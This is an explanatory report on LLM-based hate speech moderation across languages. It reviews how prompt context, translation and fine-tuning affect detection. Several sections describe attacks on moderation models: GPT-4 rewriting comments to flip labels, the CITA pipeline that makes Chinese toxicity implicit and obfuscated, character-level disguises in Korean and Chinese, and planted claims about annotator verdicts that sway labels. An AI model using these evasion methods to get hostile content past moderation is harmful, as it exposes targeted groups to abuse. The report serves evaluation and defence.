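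Swearing differs between languages too. *SPAR-Hate* (2026) notes that a model applied to a new language can mistake its harmless taboo expressions for hate. The groups that hate speech rules protect also depend on the country. Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) had local experts list these groups for *SEAHateCheck*, a Southeast Asian test set, using national legislation. People living with HIV are listed for the Philippines and Vietnam but not for Indonesia or Thailand. Norms also shift over time, so *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) recommends regularly updating labelling guidelines together with the communities they affect.

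### Six ways to put context in a prompt

An operator can supply this kind of context in several ways. For the football forum, they might look like this:

| Method | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Naming the community | "Most members are Scottish." |
| Explaining local terms | "'Numpty' means a silly person and is usually friendly teasing." |
| Retrieving background | A note from a web search that the club sold its captain this morning. |
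| Giving examples in the language | "Away ye go, that was never a penalty, ya numpty": No. |
| Writing the prompt in the language | The rules and the question in Scots. |
| Translating the post | "Was that offside? Get your eyes tested, you silly person." |

The translation is accurate, but it sounds more hostile than the original because "silly person" has none of the warmth of "numpty".

### Naming a country or a persona

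The easiest context to add is a single sentence saying where a post comes from. *Hate Personified* (Masud, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's FlanT5-XXL, both now old. It used 1,580 English posts that people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, South Africa and Singapore had each labelled as hateful or not. GPT-3.5 judged a random 500 of them. The study asked the models about each post with and without a sentence naming its country of origin, then measured agreement with that country's annotators.

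FlanT5's agreement with annotators rose for all five countries when the prompt named the country. GPT-3.5 still agreed less with annotators in South Africa and Singapore than with those in the other three, even when the prompt named the country. A country name only helps the model draw on what it learned in training, and GPT-3.5's training data probably covered American norms better than Singaporean ones.

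Naming the language also raised GPT-3.5's agreement with human labels on Arabic, French, German and Hindi posts. Platforms usually store a post's language and often its location, so adding them to the prompt takes almost no extra work.

Masud and colleagues also told the models to imagine being a particular kind of person. These are some of GPT-3.5's results:

| Persona | Share of posts labelled hateful | Agreement with the majority label (kappa) |
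|---|---|---|
| Man | 46% | 0.57 |
| Woman | 54% | 0.52 |
| White person | 56% | 0.52 |
| Black person | 64% | 0.50 |
| Liberal | 53% | 0.61 |
| Conservative | 47% | 0.48 |

Without a persona, the kappa was 0.52. Most personas therefore changed how many posts the model flagged without bringing its labels much closer to the human majority.

One objection to country labels and personas is that they invite stereotypes. A model told to answer as a Black person may be reproducing a common idea of how Black people react to hostile posts. The experiment cannot show whether this happened, because Masud and colleagues had no separate labels from each demographic group. If Black annotators would also have flagged more posts, the model's shift was accurate. The researchers warn that a model's sensitivity to such cues can come from its own biases.

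The evidence for country names is stronger, because the researchers compared the model's answers with labels from people in each country. An operator has good reason to tell the model where a post comes from, but much less reason to ask it to answer as someone from that country. Adding the country name is still worth testing on labelled local posts, since FlanT5 and GPT-3.5 responded to it differently.

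Other people's supposed verdicts also easily changed both models' labels. When the prompt said that a person of a given background had labelled the post not hateful, FlanT5 flagged at most 3% of posts, although about 45% were hateful. Labels also changed when the prompt gave a made-up percentage of annotators who had found the post hateful. A context note should therefore give facts about the language or community and leave out any opinion on the post. It should also leave out counts of user reports, which people can inflate on purpose.

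### Explaining local terms

A short explanation works well when the model has not learned what a word means. Reclaimed slurs are a different problem because the model has usually learned both the derogatory and the reclaimed meaning and must identify which one applies.

Chance and Chang compared a task-only prompt with one that also defined and explained reclaimed and derogatory use. The definitions changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. A model could write a convincing explanation that cited in-group pride and still give the wrong label. The researchers could not steer the systems whose policy is outside the prompt at all.

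A general definition of reclaiming does not identify the speaker or the audience, but the operator may know both. If a forum exists for members of a particular community, the operator can state this in the prompt, which gives the model some evidence about the author that is not in the post. Chance and Chang conclude that correcting these mistakes takes judgment about context that definitions cannot provide, and facts about the forum would supply only part of that context.

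Definitions did more in a Bengali test by Prome, Tamiti and Barua (2025), in *Leveraging the Potential of Prompt Engineering for Hate Speech Detection*. They translated comments into English and gave 500 of them to the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, which they had already fine-tuned on a small sample of hate speech data. The F1 scores are averages over the hateful and acceptable classes, weighted by size:

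| Prompt | F1 |
|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.34 |
| With a definition of hate speech | 0.35 |
| With definitions of hate speech and acceptable speech | 0.40 |
| The same definitions in reverse order | 0.44 |
| Four examples | 0.33 |
| Eight examples | 0.35 |
| Sixteen examples | 0.38 |

All of these scores are poor. About half the comments in the dataset are hateful, so giving every comment the same label would score about 0.33, and tossing a coin would score about 0.50. The model also refused to classify many comments. These refusals, the model's age and the fine-tuning make the results a weak guide to how a current model would perform.

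Defining acceptable speech helped more than defining hate speech alone, which fits the earlier finding that exceptions in a policy reduce wrong flags. But the gain had little to do with Bengali, since the two definitions raised F1 more on English comments, from 0.38 to 0.53.

Explanations of local terms can also cause a model to flag harmless text. If an operator tells the model that some people use the name of a fruit as a coded insult, it may start flagging recipes. For this reason, *SPAR-Hate* treats cultural knowledge as weak context and keeps only findings that the text supports. An operator can do something similar by asking the model to quote the words that show who the insult is aimed at.

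### Retrieving background for each post

Nobody can write a glossary that covers every event, meme and public figure in a country. Park and colleagues therefore built a system that looks up the background to each Korean comment. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o marks the phrases in a comment and its headline that depend on Korean history, attitudes or internet culture.
2. The system searches the web, and GPT-4o writes a factual note from the results without judging the comment.
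3. Three copies of GPT-4o read the comment and the note, then vote. A unanimous vote is final.
4. If the copies disagree, three people who are not Korean read the same note and decide by majority.

The people were graduate students, two from Indonesia and one from Germany. The system correctly classified 78% of 171 comments chosen because they require cultural knowledge, compared with an average of 71% for GPT-4o without the notes.

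The human moderators account for only a small part of the improvement. The three copies agreed on 143 comments and judged 112 of them correctly. The moderators decided the other 28 and judged 21 correctly. Based on the published accuracy of each copy, the copies' majority vote would have been correct on 17 of those 28. Replacing the moderators with that vote would have lowered the system's accuracy from 78% to about 75%. The rest of the gain over 71% must come from the notes, the voting, or both.

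The only test of the notes alone used 12 comments. With notes, GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 67% to 92%, and the average for three non-Korean moderators rose from 22% to 61%. These gains are large, but the researchers picked the comments by hand, and the moderators had already judged them once without the notes.

The full system helped most with internet culture, where accuracy rose from 60% to 80%. On comments that depended on Korean attitudes, accuracy rose from 69% to 78%. On those that required factual knowledge, accuracy fell from 78% to 75%, a difference of about two comments. GPT-4o's training data may already have covered most of the historical names, in which case a search would add little.

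The system cannot catch a unanimous mistake, and it made 31 of them. Unanimous votes were wrong 13% of the time on comments where the original Korean annotators had all agreed, and 45% of the time where they had disagreed. Copies of one model share the same gaps in knowledge, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Mixing models did not fix this. In a separate comparison, unanimous votes were right 72% of the time for a group of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5, compared with 75% for three copies of GPT-4o.

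The system is still useful for a platform without Korean staff, since it sent only 28 of the 171 comments to people. The notes also help foreign moderators. But native speakers should check a sample of the unanimous decisions, because nobody else in the process will notice when the model's interpretation is wrong.

### Examples and instructions in the language of the post

*Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?* (Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser, 2025) makes the broadest comparison of prompts, covering eight languages. It tests four open-weight models, including 7- to 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Some prompts define hate speech, request reasoning or tell the model to translate the post first. A "cultural" prompt asks the model to consider the linguistic and cultural context but provides no facts about it. The few-shot prompts add up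 to five examples from the same dataset, in the language of the post.

The researchers also fine-tuned two smaller multilingual classifiers on each dataset. The table gives each approach's best F1 score on real posts. Each score is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the hateful and acceptable classes.

| Language | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
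| Portuguese | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Hindi | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Arabic | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| French | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Italian | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| German | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Turkish | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Adding examples to the prompt improved scores in six languages and lowered them in Arabic and French. For some models, the improvement in German was larger than the table suggests. Llama's score rose from 0.50, its best zero-shot result, to 0.78 with five examples and the cultural prompt. The examples came from the same dataset as the test posts, so the model may have learned how that dataset was labelled as well as something about German.

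Asking a model to consider culture did little on its own. The cultural prompt was the best zero-shot choice for only two of the 31 combinations of model and language. It did better with examples, where it was part of the best prompt for four of 16 combinations. Examples may give the model something specific to apply the instruction to, although the researchers did not test this.

No single prompt worked best for every language, so Ghorbanpour and colleagues recommend trying several for each new language, which requires labelled posts in that language. Their table reports the best score from many prompts, so an operator who picks one without testing should expect lower scores.

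Fine-tuning did clearly better than prompting in Spanish and Turkish, but it needs more labeled posts. Prompting was competitive with a classifier trained on 100 to 200 posts in Spanish, 300 to 400 in Hindi or 600 to 700 in German. With more posts than that, fine-tuning usually did better.

The result reversed on HateCheck, a collection of short sentences written to test particular skills, such as recognising a negated insult. Few-shot prompting scored between 0.66 and 0.90 in the seven languages tested. The fine-tuned classifiers scored at most 0.74, and only about 0.25 in Arabic, Hindi and French. Around two thirds of HateCheck's sentences are hateful, so labelling them all acceptable would score about 0.24. The classifiers had apparently learned to recognise hate in one set of tweets but missed almost all of it elsewhere. A platform whose posts differ from the available training data may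 therefore do better with a prompt, even in a language with thousands of labelled examples.

There is less evidence on writing the instructions themselves in another language. When Masud and colleagues did this, GPT-3.5 gave no usable answer for 222 of 500 Arabic posts and 131 of 500 Hindi posts. Two open-weight models built for those languages did worse, with 378 unusable answers in Arabic and 477 in Hindi. Current models follow instructions far better, but an operator should still count unusable answers before switching the prompt from English to another language.

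### Translating the post first

Models generally know English best, so translating posts into English might be a simple solution. *Is Hate Lost in Translation?* (Chan, Nguyen and Joshi, 2024) tested this on hate speech against LGBTQ people. GPT-3.5 classified each post in its original language, translated it, and then classified the translation.

| Posts | F1, original | F1, translated | Recall, original | Recall, translated |
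|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Chinese | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Mixed English and Tamil | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

Translation lowered F1 by four to six points in each case, mainly because the model missed more hate. In the English–Tamil posts, precision rose from 0.28 to 0.35, but recall fell by two fifths.

Native speakers who examined the errors found that slang often caused them. GPT-3.5 translated a southern Italian slur for gay men as "rich man", because the two words look alike in Italian. Tamil speakers use a certain number as slang for transgender people, and GPT-3.5 interpreted it as a score out of ten. Once a translation replaces a slur with a harmless phrase, no later step can recover it. GPT-3.5 also made the opposite error when it translated an Italian religious curse, a common expression of rage, word for word and then labelled it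 as hate against LGBTQ people.

Other results favour translation. Ghorbanpour and colleagues cite a 2024 study of three South Asian languages in which translation worked better than prompting in the original language. In their own tests, telling the model to translate first was the best zero-shot prompt for Qwen in Spanish and Turkish. Translation probably helps when the model is much better at English than at the original language and the hate doesn't depend on slang.

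An operator can also include both the original text and its English translation in the prompt, so the model can use the translation for the general meaning and still have the original words. Chan and colleagues did not try this, but a platform could easily test it.

### Languages the model barely knows

All of these methods assume that the model can more or less read the post. A second objection to them is that no amount of context can replace knowledge of the language. Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro (2025) provide the strongest evidence for this objection in *Large Language Models as Detectors or Instigators of Hate Speech*. They collected comments in Afaan Oromo, Amharic and Tigrigna, three of Ethiopia's most widely spoken languages, along with English comments from the same online discussions. The test set contained 1,000 comments in each language, half of them hateful. The prompt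 defined hate speech in English and gave six labelled examples in the language of the comments.

On plain English, GPT-4o was 88% accurate and the best model reached 91%. In the Ethiopian languages, accuracy ranged from about 37% to 54% across ten models, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o caught only 8% of the hateful posts in Afaan Oromo.

The 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had the highest F1 across the three languages, 0.67 in Amharic, but it flagged 986 of the 1,000 posts. Flagging every post in a balanced test set also gives an F1 of 0.67, so the score doesn't show whether the model understood any Amharic.

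Models performed poorly on posts that mixed languages, even when most models handled one of the languages well. GPT-4o's recall fell from 86% to 15% on English posts mixed with Ethiopian languages. People in multilingual countries often mix languages, and some may do it to avoid detection.

These results support the objection for the models tested, which performed at about chance even with a definition and relevant examples. But most of these models were small, and today's best models may be far better at Amharic. Ibrahim and colleagues also used only one prompt design, and adding a glossary or translation might have helped.

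SEAHateCheck covers languages that models know better. It contains over 13,000 checked test sentences in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, which the researchers made by filling in translated templates. A second, more colloquial set comes from an LLM prompted to write casual, local language. The table gives F1 scores for OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 12 models tested, and Google's Gemini:

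| Language | o3, templates | o3, colloquial | Gemini, templates | Gemini, colloquial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Tagalog | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Thai | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Vietnamese | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

Every score is lower on colloquial text, and the drop is largest for Gemini in Tagalog. Bad test sentences probably explain some of this. When native speakers checked 100 colloquial Tagalog sentences, only 61% met all the quality criteria.

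The open-weight model Pangea had no Tagalog in its multilingual training and scored only 0.54 on the Tagalog template sentences. Fine-tuning on labelled posts raised the score to 0.68, so training supplied at least some of what the model was missing.

Some failures, however, were not language problems. Across languages, models did worst on counter-speech, in which someone quotes hate to condemn it, and they also struggled with sentences that negate a hateful statement. GPT-5.5 made the same kind of error in English when it treated a quoted claim as the chatbot's own. A policy rule that explicitly allows quotation for criticism might fix this, but a note about Thai culture will not. The models were also weaker on groups that appear less often in training data. On the colloquial sentences, F1 was between 0.70 and 0.78 for hate based on religion or ethnicity, but often below 0.60 for disability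 and for people living with HIV. Ng and colleagues left posts in mixed languages for future work.

Test sets like these contain a far higher proportion of hate speech than a platform does. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all posted on one day in September 2022. On average, 0.29% were hateful, so even a false positive rate of 1% would produce more wrong flags than correct ones.

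Tested zero-shot on these tweets, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only with very low precision. It performed particularly poorly in non-European languages. But it also did worse in English than in several other European languages, so the amount of training text cannot fully explain these differences.

Poor detection in a language also increases the number of moderators needed. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which older trained classifiers ranked tweets and people reviewed the highest-ranked ones. About 1,000 moderators could prevent much of the exposure to hate in German. Arabic needed at least ten times as many for a comparable result, partly because of the volume of posts and weaker detection.

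The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published on October 1, treats much of this as an open question. The Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, is preparing guidance for the whole industry and has had early, confidential access to Meta's new LLM-based system. It asks the public for research on LLM moderation in low-resource languages, which have little digital text and few labelled datasets, and on how models can analyse context without bias or invented information. When Meta announced its plans in March, the Board listed better moderation in these languages as a potential benefit but warned that LLMs struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. The call for research contains no measurements. The Ethiopian results suggest that the Board should ask for figures on each language, since a global average could hide a language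 in which the system does little better than chance.

### A test of language, location and altered text

Hossain, Roy and Das (2025), in *Evaluation of Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models and Geographical Contextualization*, examined several of these problems together. They took 1,000 comments from the Arab world, Bangladesh, India, China, and Russia or Ukraine, and translated them into English. They tested the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama and the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder. All three models date from 2023, and the last two were built for programming.

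The models had to guess which region each comment came from as well as label it because, despite the study's title, the prompt did not give the region. The experiment therefore measured whether they could recognise a location, not whether knowing it would help them label comments.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Correct region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 16% | 24% | 33% | 37 of 94 |
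| Code Llama | 35% | 41% | 71% | 37 of 353 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 27% | 35% | 53% | 63 of 265 |

The last column includes only hateful comments that the model had correctly flagged. Random guessing among five regions would be right about 20% of the time. Code Llama was right less often than that, DeepSeek-Coder slightly more often, and Llama 2 about twice as often.

A more basic problem is that the other columns, taken together, imply that none of the models labelled a single harmless comment correctly. All 353 comments that Code Llama got right, for instance, were hateful. For Llama 2, the numbers add up only if the researchers scored about 586 comments, which suggests that the rest had no usable answer. A model that flagged everything would have done better than all three. A mistake in the labels or in the software that read the answers seems at least as likely as three models failing in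 this way.

Hossain and colleagues suspected that Google Translate was causing the problem and ran a small test on 200 Bengali comments. Code Llama's accuracy was 33% with Google's translations, 31% with GPT-3.5's and 31.5% with a larger Code Llama's. Changing the translator made almost no difference, so the problem may have had another cause.

The adversarial test used 50 English comments, some hateful and some not. Hossain and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rewrite them so that the models would change their labels. They then counted how many of each model's correct answers became wrong:

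| Model | Correct on the original comments | Wrong after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 24 of 50 | 15 of 24 |
| Code Llama | 22 of 50 | 2 of 22 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 25 of 50 | 1 of 25 |

The study reports a misclassification rate of 62.5% for Llama 2. This is not an attack success rate, because the comments included harmless ones. The low numbers for the other two models don't prove that they are robust. Both were right on no more than half of the original comments, and a model that gives nearly every comment the same label will rarely change its answer when someone rewrites the text.

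All 50 comments were in English, so the test also did not measure evasion in other languages or whether cultural context would help detect it. The rewriting sometimes changed the meaning of the comments. In the only example the study gives, GPT-4 removed both the slur and the name of the group under attack. Llama 2 labelled the new version as not hateful, which the study counts as an error, although many human moderators would probably have agreed with that label.

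## How altered spelling and indirect wording cause misses

In Hossain and colleagues' test, GPT-4 got a comment past Llama 2 by deleting both the slur and the mention of the targeted group, which left little hostility to detect. People who want to insult someone undetected have a harder task, because their audience still has to understand the insult. Researchers call a text adversarial if people understand it but a classifier mislabels it.

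Writers can hide hostility in two ways. Obfuscation alters spelling, characters or script, so the model may fail to recognise a word that readers still recognise. Indirect wording leaves the words unaltered and relies on readers to infer the insult. Software can correct some altered spellings, but this does not help with indirect wording.

### What a changed letter does to the tokens

The tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, works from a fixed vocabulary. Many tokenizers build this vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters, finds the pair that most often occurs side by side in a large collection of text, merges it into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. Common words are therefore often single tokens. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) point out in *TokSuite* that even a typo such as "teh" can get its own token if it is frequent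 enough.

To work out what a text means, a model starts from the vector it learned for each token in training. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "assembly", which is one token when spelled correctly but can become two, "ass" and "sembly", with an extra "s". "Sembly" is rare, so the model has had little chance to learn a useful vector for it, while "ass" is common but has nothing to do with assemblies. A reader hardly notices the typo, but the model has to reconstruct the word from two misleading pieces. It could even flag this harmless word by mistake, because "ass" is mildly rude.

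Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured how much damage such changes do. They corrupted texts at random, either by dropping some of the words or by replacing the same share of the characters. Replacing characters changed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as dropping words. They then tested nine embedding models on how well their vectors matched human ratings of how similar two sentences are. The results closely followed this curve:

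share of the original score kept = e^(−kε)

Here ε is the share of words or characters corrupted, and a higher k means a faster decline. For dropped words, k was between 1.41 and 1.57, compared with 5.68 to 8.70 for replaced characters. The models therefore kept about 85% to 87% of their score with a tenth of the words missing, but only 42% to 57% with a tenth of the characters replaced.

This comparison exaggerates the harm done to each word. If words have five letters, replacing a tenth of the letters damages about 41% of the words. Tao and colleagues also found that, for the same amount of change in the tokens, removing an important word altered a sentence's vector more than misspelling one did, so a misspelled word evidently keeps some of its meaning.

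Missing words affected the nine models almost identically, but changed characters affected them quite differently. The same pattern appeared in 18 LLMs, though it was weaker. Tao and colleagues attribute it to differences between tokenizers. Operators therefore should not assume that one model will resist obfuscation because another did.

Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 small models that differed only in their tokenizers. They asked the models easy questions in five languages, such as what the capital of France is, with and without everyday spelling variations. A model that works on individual bytes and one with an unconventional tokenizer were much more robust than those with standard tokenizers. Misspellings and similar noise did more harm in the other languages than in English.

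### When the model can still work out the word

Larger models can often work out misspelled words from context. *LiteToken* reports that misspelling words in ordinary questions lowered performance by 1.78% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 and 0.98% for the 32-billion-parameter version.

Unusual tokens alone are not enough to stop a model that can follow instructions from understanding text. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) gave models correctly spelled text split into single characters. Instruction-trained models could handle this, but models without that training produced mostly gibberish, with at most 32% of the words being common English ones. LLM moderators have had instruction training, so they should cope with odd splits as long as the spelling is correct.

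Altered spelling is harder to moderate because the altered word may be the only evidence of a violation. If the model doesn't recognize the single hostile word in a post, the post may look harmless. A misspelling matters less in a question about the capital of France, which still makes sense with one word misspelled.

### Altered Korean posts

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *KOTOX*, tested this on Korean, whose writing system offers many ways to change a word. Each written syllable is a block of two or more letters, so people can alter one letter and keep the rest. The researchers define 17 types of change in five classes:

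- changes that keep roughly the same sound
- changes that keep roughly the same look
- borrowings from other scripts and languages
- changes to spacing or syllable order
- added symbols or emoji

The dataset starts with 2,294 pairs of posts, one toxic and one neutral, and includes three altered versions of each pair, using two, three or four types of change. Native Korean speakers could still recover the original text, but all of them had used online communities for at least six years, so other Koreans might find the hardest posts less clear.

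The classification scores come from three BERT-style classifiers, which take no written instructions. Each cell of the table shows the F1 score on plain posts, followed by the F1 score on altered ones.

| Classifier | No further training | Trained on plain posts | Trained on altered posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 0.37 / 0.36 | 0.77 / 0.66 | 0.77 / 0.72 |
| offensiveRoBERTa | 0.33 / 0.34 | 0.92 / 0.70 | 0.92 / 0.85 |
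| toxicity-xlmr-v2 | 0.79 / 0.57 | 0.95 / 0.54 | 0.96 / 0.90 |

Three classifiers trained on plain posts to detect Korean toxicity scored 11, 22 and 41 points lower on altered posts. The 41-point drop is less reliable than the other two because of a reporting error. That classifier's score of 0.95 has a published standard deviation of 0.48, which is impossible for scores between 0 and 1.

Lee and colleagues also altered the neutral posts, so a classifier could not succeed by flagging everything that looked strange. This makes the test fairer, but it also means wrongly flagged neutral posts may account for part of the lower F1 scores.

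Detection became harder as more types of change were made to the text. HateBERT, trained on plain posts, scored 0.77 on plain text, 0.70 after two types of change, 0.65 after three and 0.63 after four. In a separate test on posts with two types of change, altered spacing caused the highest error rate. Readers easily ignore a misplaced space, but most tokenizers first split text at spaces, so moving one can change every token around it. Added symbols also caused many errors, while sound changes that follow regular pronunciation rules caused fewer.

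Lee and colleagues prompted four LLMs to rewrite altered neutral posts in standard Korean, which shows how much the models could read. The researchers scored each rewrite from 0 to 100 by how many short character sequences it shared with the original. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 16 without examples and 23 with five. Three smaller models scored between 8 and 15 without examples, between 14 and 21 with five, and between 34 and 40 after fine-tuning. Examples in the prompt helped, but all the models were still far from restoring the text. The researchers give no classification scores for different prompts.

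This measure penalises correct paraphrases, so GPT-4.1's score may understate how much it understood. The researchers found a more serious problem in the worst outputs of a fine-tuned model. When the model could not recover a word, it nearly always wrote fluent Korean with invented content, and altered characters remained in only 1% of outputs. A moderator that makes this kind of error gives no sign that it has misread the post.

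### Whether a different prompt helped in Chinese

The earlier *ToxiCloakCN* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) did compare prompts. It used 4,582 Chinese sentences, half of them offensive, and replaced 30% of the characters in each with either similar-sounding characters or emoji. The researchers chose 30% because higher shares made the sentences hard to understand. Obfuscation in general has this limit, since a post is useless to the person posting it if the intended readers can't understand it.

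They tried instructions in English and in Chinese, and also gave the model the sentence's pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese sounds in the Latin alphabet. Characters that sound the same have the same pinyin, so in theory the pinyin undoes the disguise. They did not use pinyin with emoji. The table gives GPT-4o's F1, averaged over the offensive and acceptable classes.

| Prompt | Plain | Sound-alikes | Emoji |
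|---|---|---|---|
| English instructions | 0.764 | 0.709 | 0.621 |
| Chinese instructions | 0.796 | 0.727 | 0.754 |
| English, pinyin added | 0.761 | 0.719 | – |
| Chinese, pinyin added | 0.763 | 0.741 | – |
| English, pinyin only | 0.678 | 0.649 | – |
| Chinese, pinyin only | 0.741 | 0.723 | – |

The paper concludes that adding pinyin made every model worse on sound-alikes, but GPT-4o's scores rose slightly, by 0.010 with English instructions and 0.014 with Chinese ones. These gains are probably too small to mean anything. The plain and sound-alike sentences should have the same pinyin, and three smaller models that the researchers had fine-tuned scored exactly the same on both. GPT-4o's scores on these supposedly identical inputs differed by 0.018 and 0.029, so differences of 0.02 or 0.03 could easily be chance.

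The only prompt change that clearly helped was switching the instructions from English to Chinese, which raised GPT-4o's score on emoji sentences from 0.621 to 0.754. Xiao and colleagues think using one language throughout helps the model understand the text, but they did not test this. Even with the best prompt for each set, GPT-4o scored four to six points lower on altered sentences than on plain ones.

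The study also compared GPT-4o's explanations of a few sentences with those of two Chinese-speaking students. In some cases, GPT-4o correctly labeled a sentence offensive but misunderstood it. A correct label on altered text may therefore come from a suspicious word elsewhere in the sentence. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones may read sound-alikes much better.

Ordinary fine-tuning may not help with altered text either. Ng and colleagues included altered sentences in their tests for Mandarin and Singlish, the English-based everyday language of Singapore. Fine-tuning Google's Gemma on social media posts lowered its Mandarin F1 from 0.77 to 0.65. The researchers suspect the training posts contained too few altered spellings. But Gemma's Singlish F1 rose from 0.74 to 0.86 after the same training, so other differences between the datasets probably contributed.

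### Insults without insulting words

Suppose a member of the football forum posts a long tactical analysis, and another replies, "Ah, the school holidays must have started." The second member is calling the first childish, which breaks the forum's rule against insults. To recognize the insult, a reader has to notice that the reply has nothing to do with tactics, recall that children are at home during the holidays, and conclude that the second member is comparing the analysis to a child's work.

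This is an example of implicit toxicity. Every word in the reply is common and correctly spelled, so the model receives the usual tokens, but it can still miss the insult if it fails to make the inference. If the prompt includes only the reply and not the thread, the model has almost no basis for that inference, and "acceptable" is a reasonable answer.

*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that classifiers do worse on implicit than explicit hate, and that GPT-4o often misreads hate expressed through metaphor. Ng and colleagues found that most models did well on direct threats and slurs in Southeast Asian languages but were inconsistent on implied insults, especially where the meaning depended on local idioms.

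### What CITA tests

The most detailed recent test of indirect wording is the Chinese Implicit Toxicity Attack (CITA), which Kang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harder to Defend*, published in May. They built it to evaluate detectors and to produce training data for better ones. It generates hostile replies to online discussions in three stages:

| Stage | What changes | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
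| 1. Harmful intent | A model writes a hostile reply that fits the discussion. | Whether a detector recognises hostility that is often fairly open |
| 2. Implicit toxicity | The model expresses the hostility more indirectly. | Whether the detector can infer hostility without obvious words |
| 3. Obfuscation | Other models alter some of the characters. | Whether the detector still recognises the text after surface changes |

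The researchers used 1,361 discussions for the evaluation. The first stage produced 725 toxic replies and the second 1,055. In the third stage, they made four versions of each of the 1,055 replies by substituting characters that sound alike or emoji, swapping neighbouring characters, or mixing in traditional Chinese script.

They report the attack success rate:

attack success rate = toxic texts labelled safe / all toxic texts

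The attack success rate is 100% minus recall. After the second stage, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had an attack success rate of 67.5%, so it missed about 712 of the 1,055 toxic replies.

Counting only toxic texts as successful attacks matters because the easiest way to get a text past a detector is to make it harmless. In one experiment, the researchers trained the generator only to avoid detection, and human annotators found 9.6% of its output toxic. If harmless texts had counted, the other 90% would have been recorded as successes.

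### How often the detectors missed

Kang and colleagues tested seven detectors: commercial moderation services from the Chinese companies Tencent and Baidu, three commercial LLMs, and two open-weight Chinese LLMs. They also ran the detectors on five public datasets of toxic Chinese posts. The first column of figures is the average over those datasets.

| Detector | Public datasets | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
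|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 80.5% | 84.1% | 90.3% | 91.8% |
| Baidu | 82.7% | 83.7% | 90.1% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.6% | 70.9% | 79.2% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.8% | 55.9% | 67.5% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.8% | 55.2% | 64.9% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.6% | 32.6% | 44.8% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.4% | 34.2% | 41.8% | 41.6% |
| Average | 54.4% | 59.5% | 68.4% | 69.5% |

The average detector missed 69.5% of CITA's posts, but the same detectors already missed between 52% and 60% of the posts in each public dataset. The 69.5% figure therefore overstates the effect of the attack, which adds about 15 percentage points to the average miss rate on public datasets, or 10 to the rate on the hardest one. Out of 200 violations, the average detector would catch about 91 if they resembled the public posts and about 61 if they resembled CITA's.

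Most of the increase within CITA came from indirect wording, which raised the average miss rate from 59.5% to 68.4% and increased misses for every detector by 6 to 12 points. The surface changes added only about one point.

The effect also depended on the kind of hostility in the original posts. The table compares the first two stages for two of the LLMs:

| Original post | GPT-5.4, stage 1 | GPT-5.4, stage 2 | Claude, stage 1 | Claude, stage 2 |
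|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | 44% | 51% | 40% | 49% |
| Discrimination | 66% | 74% | 66% | 70% |
| Stereotype | 36% | 60% | 42% | 60% |
| Sarcasm | 60% | 83% | 58% | 81% |

Replies based on sarcastic posts were the hardest to detect, and those based on stereotypes became much harder in the second stage. Sarcasm usually depends on the remark it responds to, which the detectors did not see.

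### Why the surface changes added so little

Obfuscation had only a small effect in the third stage because the replies by then contained few openly hostile words to disguise. It had a larger effect in the Korean and Chinese tests, which altered posts that were often openly offensive.

The effect also varied among the four kinds of surface change. For GPT-5.4, Claude, Gemini and Qwen together, misses averaged 64.1% before the changes. Sound-alike characters raised this to 68.1%. Swapped characters and traditional script each raised it by only about one percentage point, and emoji lowered it slightly to 63.6%. The effect of sound-alikes was largest for Qwen, whose misses rose from 44.8% to 53.0%.

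Altering text can make it easier to catch. Kang and colleagues usually altered replies with small models they had trained to make each kind of change. When they used an untrained model instead, GPT-5.4, Claude and Qwen missed an average of 45.4% of the altered replies, compared with 59.1% of the same replies before alteration. The detectors may have treated the clumsy changes as suspicious, or the untrained model may have changed what the replies meant.

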